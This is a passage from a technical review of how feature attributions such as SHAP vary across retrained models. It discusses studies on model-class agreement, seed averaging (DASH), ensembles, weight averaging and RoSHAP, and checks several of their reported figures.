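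Hwang and colleagues found the same problem with Euclidean distance in real explanations. They set a threshold for each measure by simulating random explanations, then counted how many pairs of SHAP explanations differed by more than that threshold. For Euclidean distance, the share rounded to 0% on every dataset. But for FT-Transformer, an attention-based network for tabular data, the top three features differed by more than their threshold in 24–30% of pairs on three datasets and 49% on the fourth, Give Me Some Credit, which has 45,000 loan records. The 0% and 49% cannot be compared directly because the thresholds came from different random models.

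Changes in the leading feature are easier to interpret because they need no threshold. On the two smallest datasets, the usual leading feature ranked first in 96–97% of explanations. On Give Me Some Credit, it ranked first in 70%, and two explanations of the same applicant had different leading features 43% of the time. These changes came from explaining one trained network with different background rows, so they show how much the choice of measure matters but don't measure the effect of retraining.

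Hwang and colleagues compared retraining with explainer noise, using five training seeds for each type of model. Retraining generally mattered more on the datasets with 392 and 988 rows, while the explainer mattered more on those with about 45,000. Neural networks often varied more than the other models. However, the training seed also controlled model selection, so two seeds could produce networks with different settings as well as different starting weights.

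With the trained model fixed, explanations usually varied less for confident predictions (above 90% or below 10%) than for predictions near 50%. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, explanations of confident predictions varied more for several types of model. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions there are small and close together, so minor changes can reorder them.

### Agreement within and between model classes

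Thackshanaramana (2026) concludes in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* that accurate models of the same hypothesis class agree on their explanations and that models of different classes often don't. A hypothesis class is the set of functions that a type of model can represent, such as all linear functions. The main study included no neural networks. It used 24 datasets and five types of model, four based on trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forests) and one linear (logistic regression).

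Thackshanaramana trained each type of model with three seeds on every dataset, 360 models in total, and for each dataset and seed compared the models only on test cases where all five predicted the same class, about 68% of cases on average. Thackshanaramana then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between two models' SHAP values for each case, and counted a correlation below 0.5 as substantial disagreement. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. Over all pairs, 35.4% of correlations were below 0.5.

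These experiments compare different algorithms trained with the same seed, so they do not measure the effect of retraining. A separate experiment compared seeds on 20 datasets. With the data split fixed, two XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369. Thackshanaramana takes this as proof that random variation in training explains none of the disagreement.

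That conclusion doesn't extend to neural networks. By default, XGBoost builds each tree from all the rows and features, so changing the seed doesn't change the model, as in Caraker and colleagues' experiments with boosted trees. The perfect agreement therefore comes from comparing copies of the same model.

A further experiment added a dense network, with very different results:

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Correlation below 0.5 |
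|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Network and network | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Network and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Network and linear | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two networks agreed only slightly more than a network and a tree-based model did, and much less than two tree-based models did, even though the tree comparisons included different algorithms (XGBoost and random forests). Thackshanaramana suggests that the networks differed because of their starting weights and training order, but did not test this and calls the result a limitation of the theory. The paper doesn't state how many network seeds were used, so readers can't judge how precise the 34.4% is.

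None of the tabular studies described so far separates the starting weights from everything else a seed controls. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in the wider literature, where no earlier study had systematically compared the individual sources of training randomness within one experimental framework.

Thackshanaramana also offers a proof that tree-based models with the same predictions will have the same SHAP values once they have enough data. This can fail when one input is a copy of another. One tree might split only on x₁ and another only on its copy, x₂. Their predictions match for every real case, but standard SHAP software gives all the credit to x₁ in the first tree and to x₂ in the second. More data would not help, because x₁ and x₂ would still be identical.

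One of the paper's examples also needs correcting. It compares two explanations of why a defendant was rated likely to reoffend. XGBoost's largest scores are 0.38 for prior convictions and 0.24 for age, while logistic regression's are 0.42 for age and 0.29 for prior convictions. Thackshanaramana gives the rank correlation between the full lists as 0.30, but the published scores give about 0.7. That is high enough to count as agreement under the paper's threshold, even though the two explanations rank different features first.

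The paper proposes scoring the reliability of individual cases by the average rank correlation over all pairs of models. When four models averaged above 0.7, a fifth agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. This test used the five models from the main study, so it does not show whether the score can predict how much a network's explanation would change after retraining.

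### The number of features

Rank correlation can be low even when two models' attributions match on every important feature. Suppose one of 100 features scores 1 in both models, and the other 99 score near 0.001, in a separate random order in each model. The cosine similarity is almost exactly 1, but the average rank correlation is only about 0.03, because rank correlation counts every position equally.

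This could partly explain another of Thackshanaramana's findings, that agreement falls as the number of features rises. On CNAE-9, a text dataset with 856 features, 61.4% of pairs had a correlation below 0.5, compared with 12.3% on a banknote dataset with four features. Thackshanaramana attributes this to interactions between features, which a tree can represent and a linear model can't. But most of the 856 features probably had very small attributions, and their order could differ between models without affecting the main explanation.

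The paper's sample code also ranks features by their signed SHAP values, so a feature that strongly lowers the prediction comes last, after features that hardly matter. This is a reasonable way to compare directions of influence, but most readers would expect a ranking by importance.

Comparing top-three lists avoids the problem of unimportant features, but the agreement between lists also depends on the number of features. On 20 of the datasets, at least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of the comparisons, and all three differed in 8.0%. Any two top-three lists drawn from four features must share at least two, while two random lists drawn from 30 features have nothing in common 72% of the time. It is therefore hard to tell whether 8.0% is high or low, because it is an average over datasets with such different numbers of features.

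### Choosing the top ten genes

Gene-expression data have thousands of features, and researchers may be able to test only the few top-ranked genes in the laboratory. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained dense networks with five seeds to recognise blood cells exposed to interferon-β, a protein involved in the response to viruses. They ranked the genes by average absolute attribution over test cells and found that the rankings were reproducible across seeds.

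The study compared integrated gradients, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks), and its own method, causal integrated gradients, which uses a map of which genes regulate which others. This method credits a regulator for both its direct effect on the output and its effects through the genes it controls.

Causal integrated gradients gave the most stable rankings for genes at the top of one regulatory network, perhaps partly because of how it combines credit. Suppose a regulator affects two genes equally, and one neural network relies on the first gene while another relies on the second. The regulator receives the same indirect credit in both neural networks, because that credit depends on the two genes' combined influence. As with blocks of neighbouring ocean cells, the total can be stable even though the neural networks still differ in how they divide it.

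The top ten genes can change between seeds even when the overall ranking is reproducible. If each gene's rank is expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, unrelated rankings from different seeds would give each gene's rank a standard deviation of about 0.29. A typical standard deviation of 0.10 would imply a rank correlation of about 0.88 between two runs, which most people would call stable. But in a list of 5,000 genes, a typical gene would still move by about 500 places.

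Genes at the top usually move less than that because their scores are further apart. If the scores follow a normal distribution in each run, two runs with a rank correlation of 0.88 would share four or five of their top ten genes. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the rank correlation would be 0.73 and the runs would share only two or three. The overlap could be much greater if a few genes have far larger scores than the rest. Researchers who need a short list should check how often each gene reaches the top ten across seeds, because a summary of the whole ranking mostly describes genes they will never test.

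The choice of method also changes which genes rank highest. Michiels and colleagues checked whether each method's list contained disproportionately many transcription factors (genes whose proteins control other genes) that respond to interferon-β. The lists from causal integrated gradients did at every length tested, but the top five to ten genes from integrated gradients and DeepSHAP did not. Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP were better at finding genes whose activity differed between exposed and unexposed cells. A researcher could therefore get a consistent top ten from each method and still have to decide whether to look for regulators or the genes they control.

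## Averaging over seeds and other ways to get stable attributions

Averaging attributions over independently trained networks reduces the variation between seeds. It cannot remove an error that all the networks share, and the result describes the collection of networks instead of any single one. Some other methods give less detail, because they score groups of features or leave some pairs of features unranked. Others change how the networks are trained.

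### How much averaging helps

The mean attribution over n independent networks has the same signal as a single network and 1/√n of the noise, so the SNR grows as √n. Woerl and colleagues measured an SNR of 0.59 for input gradients on Imagenette. Averaging 30 such networks would raise it to 0.59 × √30, or about 3.2. On the similarity scale used earlier, two single networks score 0.26, two averages of ten would score 0.78, and two averages of 30 would score 0.91, so most of the gain comes from the first ten networks.

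The number of networks that must be averaged to rank two features reliably depends on how often single networks reverse the usual order. Caraker and colleagues derive a formula for this number, assuming that the gap between the two features' attributions is normally distributed across networks. To keep the share of averages with the reversed order at or below 5%, each average must include at least 2.71/SNR² networks, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of the gap.

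| Single models that reverse the order | SNR of the gap | Models to average |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.99 | 3 |
| 28% | 0.58 | 8 |
| 35% | 0.39 | 19 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 43 |
| 45% | 0.13 | 172 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The last row applies if two features are equally important on average. Their averages get closer together as the number of models grows, but one feature almost always has a slightly higher average, and a new set of models is equally likely to rank either one first.

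Averaging over seeds can also make an arbitrary ranking look certain. In the earlier regression example, the sample happened to favour one of two equally important inputs, and the average difference between their weights was 0.40 after 1,000 steps. Averaging 30 runs would give this difference a standard error of only 0.03, although the true difference is zero. Detecting the mistake would require new data.

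### Signed and absolute scores

An average of signed scores and an average of absolute scores can rank features differently. Suppose two networks receive two copies of one input, and their weights on the copies are (3, −1) and (−1, 3). For a case one unit above the mean, the SHAP attributions are:

| | First copy | Second copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Second network | −1 | 3 | 2 |
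| Average of signed scores | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average of absolute scores | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The signed average still adds up to the change in the prediction. The absolute average is twice as large because opposite signs no longer cancel.

Averaging over more networks does not reduce this effect. If an input's attribution is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, its signed average approaches zero but its absolute average approaches 0.8. Ranking by absolute average would then place it above an input that contributes exactly 0.5 in every network. The signed average measures the contribution the networks share, while the absolute average measures how strongly a typical network uses the input, in either direction.

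For input gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP with fixed background rows, signed averages have the further advantage of explaining a model that someone could use. The average of the networks' signed attributions is exactly the attribution of a model that averages the networks' outputs. The average of absolute scores is generally not the attribution of any such model.

A global ranking still needs absolute values, because a feature may raise the prediction for some cases and lower it for others. To let differences between networks cancel first, an analyst can average the signed scores over networks for each case, then take absolute values and average over cases.

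### DASH and the evidence for it

DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) trains multiple models with different seeds, calculates each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in each model, and then averages these values across the models. Caraker and colleagues recommend using at least 25 models. The method changes only the explanation, not the deployed model.

The proof that DASH gives tied scores to interchangeable features covers only "balanced" ensembles, in which each feature of a correlated group leads in the same number of models. With two features, an ensemble of 25 models cannot be balanced because 25 is odd. Even with 24 independent models, the chance of a 12-to-12 split is only 16%. In practice, DASH therefore needs a separate rule for deciding which features to report as tied.

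The paper's rule is a Z-test that divides the average gap between two features by its standard error and reports a tie if the result is below 1.96. Caraker and colleagues say that pairs above this threshold have a flip rate of at most about 2.5%. That rate is roughly right for averages of M models but wrong for single models. With 25 models, a Z value of 1.96 corresponds to an SNR of 0.39, so about 35% of single models would still rank the two features in the opposite order to the average.

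The main evidence for DASH comes from boosted trees. In a simulation with 20 features and a correlation of 0.9, 48% of pairs of single models ranked two features from the same group in opposite orders. The paper reports that averaging 25 models reduced this rate to below 1%. The square-root rule predicts a much smaller drop, to about 18%, if the gaps are normally distributed and all the feature pairs behave alike. Drawing overlapping ensembles from the same 50 models, or counting nearly equal averages as ties, could help explain the difference.

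The effect was less dramatic in a second simulation with ten features and the same correlation, where the flip rate fell from 18.7% for single models to 3.7% for averages of 25. Resampling the rows used to explain a single model barely changed the rate (18.8%), because resampling affects only explainer noise.

Averaging worked much less well for the hardest pair in the breast cancer data, worst perimeter and worst area:

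| Models averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 44.8% | 46.6% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |

The zero flip rate at 50 models is probably an artefact. Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models, and they do not say whether one ensemble could include the same model twice. If it could not, only one ensemble of 50 was possible, so every draw produced the same average and the flip rate had to be zero, however unstable the ranking was.

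The paper's other figures support this explanation. Caraker and colleagues put the SNR for this pair at about 0.15, which implies a flip rate of 14% to 25% for independent averages of 50 models, depending on which definition of the flip rate they used. The published rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 draws. If those draws were independent, a flip rate of 14% to 25% would almost certainly have produced some flips. The same SNR gives a Z value of about 1.06 for 50 models, so the pair would count as a tie under the paper's test, yet they say that DASH resolved it to its "true ordering". By the paper's sample-size formula, reducing the flip rate even to 5% would take about 120 models.

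A small pilot run cannot reliably show how many models a pair needs. Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating the SNR from five models, but that estimate has a standard error of about 0.45. For a pair with a true SNR of 0.15, an estimate of 0.6 would not be unusual, and the formula would then give 8 models instead of 120.

The square-root rule applies to networks as well as trees, as long as the runs are independent and their variance is finite. The recommendation of 25 models does not automatically apply to networks. For the networks trained on the breast cancer data, the average flip rate of 0.28 would require 8 models, and the rate of 0.40 for perimeter and area would require 43. But the 0.40 rate comes from only 20 networks, which is too few to distinguish it from 0.50, and at 0.50 no number of models would be enough.

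The proof that DASH treats interchangeable features equally also relies on axioms about boosted trees. The claim that the mean is the most precise unbiased average does not hold for every distribution of attributions. If a few seeds produce extreme attributions, as the authors expect in some deep networks, discarding the highest and lowest score for each feature before averaging may work better. For normally distributed scores, trimming 5% from each end requires less than 1% more models to match the mean's precision, while using the median requires 57% more.

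### Averages of neural networks

Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) ran the most informative test on networks in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*. They trained 1,000 dense ReLU networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the seed for the starting weights. They fixed the data split, did not reshuffle the training rows between epochs, and used no dropout or weight decay. Unlike the tabular studies in the previous section, this design isolates the effect of the starting weights, but it doesn't compare initialisation schemes.

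Ley and colleagues checked how often two networks gave the same applicant the same five leading features, with the same signs but in any order. They then repeated the comparison for ensembles of four networks. For DeepSHAP, the results were:

| Dataset | Features | Single networks | Four networks | Four networks, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 23 | 18% | 39% | 55% |
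| German Credit | 70 | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| Adult Income | 6 | 63% | 75% | 81% |
| Default Credit | 90 | 29% | 54% | 58% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 39% | 60% | 62% |

Changing only the starting weights therefore changed the leading features for most applicants on four of the five datasets. Ensembles of four helped on every dataset but rarely gave a dependable top five. The number of features affects these percentages. On Adult Income, which has only six features, any two lists of five must share at least four.

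Attributions kept getting more stable as ensembles grew. For input gradients on Give Me Some Credit, the median applicant's chance of keeping the same top five features rose from 50% with single networks to 95% with ensembles of 20. On HELOC, it rose from near zero to about 40% with ensembles of 12. The 50 ensembles compared had no networks in common, which avoids the problem with the DASH result for 50 models.

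The last column of the table gives results for two methods used together, both of which produce extra networks to average from those already trained. The first averages many copies of a network, each with small random changes to its weights. The second trains a curved path between two networks so that the networks along it also predict well, then averages networks from that path. On HELOC, two trained networks with both methods matched 12 ordinary ones for input gradients.

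Greater agreement does not necessarily mean better explanations. When Ley and colleagues increased the random changes to the weights, agreement sometimes kept rising while accuracy fell, so they limited the loss of accuracy to one percentage point. Random changes would also not close the gap between the coefficients of two copied inputs in a linear network. If the changes to the first layer average zero, the average of the altered networks has the same coefficients as the original, so the gap remains. The benefit must come from smoothing the network's nonlinear parts.

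Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, found a similar improvement on seven datasets. For German Credit, the top five features for the same applicant overlapped by only 27% between networks with different seeds, compared with 20% between different applicants in one network. Averaging attributions roughly doubled agreement on their main measures.

Black and colleagues' selective ensembles decline to predict when the networks' votes are too close. Two such ensembles of at least ten networks never gave conflicting predictions on the test data, but agreement on the predicted class doesn't guarantee similar attributions. They prove that two classifiers can predict the same class everywhere and still have completely different gradients almost everywhere. On German Credit, declining to predict made attributions more similar, but ensembles of ten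 left out 29% of the test cases, presumably including many of the hardest to explain consistently.

### Averaging weights instead of attributions

Averaging the weights of several networks gives one network, which takes less memory to store and less computation to explain than an ensemble. But averaging weights is a different operation from averaging outputs. Suppose a network has two ReLU units with input weights of 1 and −1 and adds their outputs, so that it computes |x|. A second network has the same units in the opposite order and computes the same function. Averaging their weights gives both units an input weight of zero, so the resulting network always outputs zero.

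In *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022) obtained stable rankings with their method, XTab. It trains a small "mask" network that gives each input a weight, repeats the training with different seeds, and averages the parameters of the resulting mask networks. They describe the starting weights as Kaiming uniform with a gain of √5, which appears to be the PyTorch default rather than Kaiming initialisation for ReLU.

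On artificial data with three informative features out of ten, XTab ranked those three in the expected order in all ten repetitions. Input gradients succeeded in five, and TabNet, a network designed for tabular data, in four. The comparison favours XTab because each of its rankings combines several trained networks, while the others use one. Averaging the input gradients of ten networks would have made the comparison fairer.

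The experiment also provides little evidence about how networks divide credit between similar inputs. The researchers drew the features independently, and the only clear correlation, about 0.64 between two of the informative features, came from shifting those features' values in different parts of the data. Uçar and Hajiramezanali list multicollinearity as a limitation and suggest that, when it occurs, XTab be used to select features rather than rank them. They also found that the averaged network could have a higher loss than the networks it came from, and that averaging worked less well for masks with five hidden layers.

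They attribute the variation between single masks mainly to initialisation, on the grounds that everything else stayed the same. But training added random noise to randomly chosen features. Unless that noise was identical in every run, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the starting weights.

### Penalising unstable features

Instead of averaging, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, lower a feature's score when its attribution varies between runs. They train a model on many random resamples of the data and add up each feature's absolute SHAP values in every run. The feature's score is then

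(1 − P₀) × m²/s,

where P₀ is the share of runs in which the total is zero, m is the median of the non-zero totals and s is the standard deviation of all the totals. A feature scores well if models use it often, strongly and consistently.

This can be misleading for correlated features. Suppose there are two copies of an input and each run uses only one of them, so that each copy has a total of 2 in half the runs and 0 in the rest. Each copy scores 0.5 × 2²/1 = 2. A third feature with a steady total of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 0.5²/0.05 = 5. The third feature ranks above both copies, even though the copies together contribute about four times as much in every run.

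The published tests of RoSHAP provide little evidence about retrained networks. The detailed tabular results cover boosted trees, random forests and logistic regression, all with a fixed seed. The only network with reported results is a vision transformer trained on 50 resamples of CIFAR-10, and those results are illustrated with a few pictures. In one picture of a ship, the most important patch moved from the water to the ship between runs. Xiang and colleagues leave randomness in the model itself to future work, so RoSHAP has not yet been shown to correct for different starting weights.

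### Group totals and partial rankings

A correlated group's total attribution can be stable even when networks divide the credit within the group differently, as Krell and colleagues found with neighbouring ocean cells. If two copies of a feature have weights (1, 1) in one network and (3, −1) in another, their signed total is 2 in both, but their absolute scores add up to 2 in the first and 4 in the second. Analysts should therefore add the signed scores within a group before taking absolute values.

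Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a group's total DASH attribution and describing it as stable. DASH scores are already absolute values, so this total can vary between networks in which the group has exactly the same overall effect. They also suggest telling readers that any feature in the group may be chosen for a model. That is reasonable for near-copies, but Caraker and colleagues group features with correlations above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, one feature explains only a quarter of the variance in another, so dropping either could lose useful information.

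The partial rankings of Laberge and colleagues order a pair of features only if every trained network agrees on the order, so they are faithful to all of those networks. But they tend to order fewer pairs as more networks are trained. If 1% of networks reverse a pair, 50 networks will all agree 60% of the time, while 1,000 almost never will.

Requiring only a majority of networks to agree on a pair's order would leave fewer pairs unranked, but it can produce a circular ranking. Suppose three networks rank three features as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three networks put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Neither requiring unanimous agreement nor ranking features by their average scores can produce such a circle.

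The choice between averaging and leaving some pairs unranked depends partly on how many pairs need a ranking. In the simulation with ten features, Caraker and colleagues also tested a method that ranks two features only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. At a correlation of 0.9, its flip rate was 3.1%, close to the 3.7% for DASH, but it ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs.

### Fixed seeds and changes to training

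Fixing the seed lets other people reproduce a ranking, but doesn't show that the ranking would survive a small change. Black and colleagues tested this by removing one training case while keeping the other sources of randomness fixed. The table gives the average overlap between the top five features for the same test case:

| Dataset | New seed | Same seed, one training case removed |
|---|---|---|
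| German Credit | 27% | 49% |
| Adult | 83% | 89% |
| Seizure | 12% | 25% |
| Warfarin dosing | 67% | 92% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 76% | 91% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 26% | 57% |
| Colorectal tissue images | 63% | 61% |

Keeping the same seed usually made the attributions more stable, which suggests that the starting weights had a lasting effect on these networks. But on German Credit, removing one of 800 training cases still changed about half of the top five features. On the tissue images, removing one case changed the attributions as much as a new seed did. Fixing the seed also doesn't stop an analyst from trying several and publishing the ranking they prefer. If half of all seeds produce that ranking, finding one takes two attempts on average.

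Changes to training can reduce the disagreement itself. Weight decay does this by shrinking the initial differences between the weights of correlated inputs. Other forms of regularisation have mixed results. In the XTab experiments, dropout and limiting the size of the weights had little effect on the stability of single masks on the artificial data, but limiting the weights made averaged masks more stable on two real datasets.

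If two inputs are known to be exact copies, a simpler solution is to give them identical initial weights in a dense first layer. Their weights then stay identical throughout training, so the two inputs receive equal attributions in every run. This method does not show which of two merely similar inputs matters more.

### Explaining one model or studying the data

The main objection to averaging is that it explains the training procedure instead of the model in use. If a bank declines a loan because one network relied heavily on the applicant's debt, an average over 25 networks might rank income first, even though the other 24 had no part in the decision. The average could also fail to describe any of the networks. If half of them rely only on income and the other half only on debt, the average gives the two features equal credit, just as it would if every network used both.

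This objection is decisive for someone auditing a particular model, but not for a researcher using networks to learn about the data. A biologist choosing genes for laboratory tests has no special interest in the network trained from seed 0. Caraker and colleagues similarly distinguish between explaining one model and explaining what a class of models learns. They present DASH as a method for the second purpose. When a single model's behaviour matters, they suggest showing its SHAP values with a warning about instability. They also recommend DASH rankings for regulatory reports, which fits poorly with this distinction because a regulator may be asking about the deployed model.

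The purpose also determines which sources of randomness to vary:

| Question | What to vary | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this model make this decision? | Nothing except the explainer's samples | The model's own attributions |
| What does this training method learn from this dataset? | Starting weights, batch order and dropout | The average and its spread over runs |
| Which features predict the target in the population? | The training data as well | The average and its spread over both data and runs |

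The full DASH procedure in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* varies the models' settings and selects models that use different features, so its average describes a broader set of models than retraining with the same settings would produce. Caraker and colleagues say that ordinary averaging over seeds is enough if the only goal is stability.

An organisation can avoid the conflict between auditing and stability by using the ensemble itself to make decisions. The average of the networks' signed attributions then explains the deployed model exactly, and retraining the whole ensemble changes this average less than retraining a single network would change that network's attributions. However, every prediction requires running all the networks.
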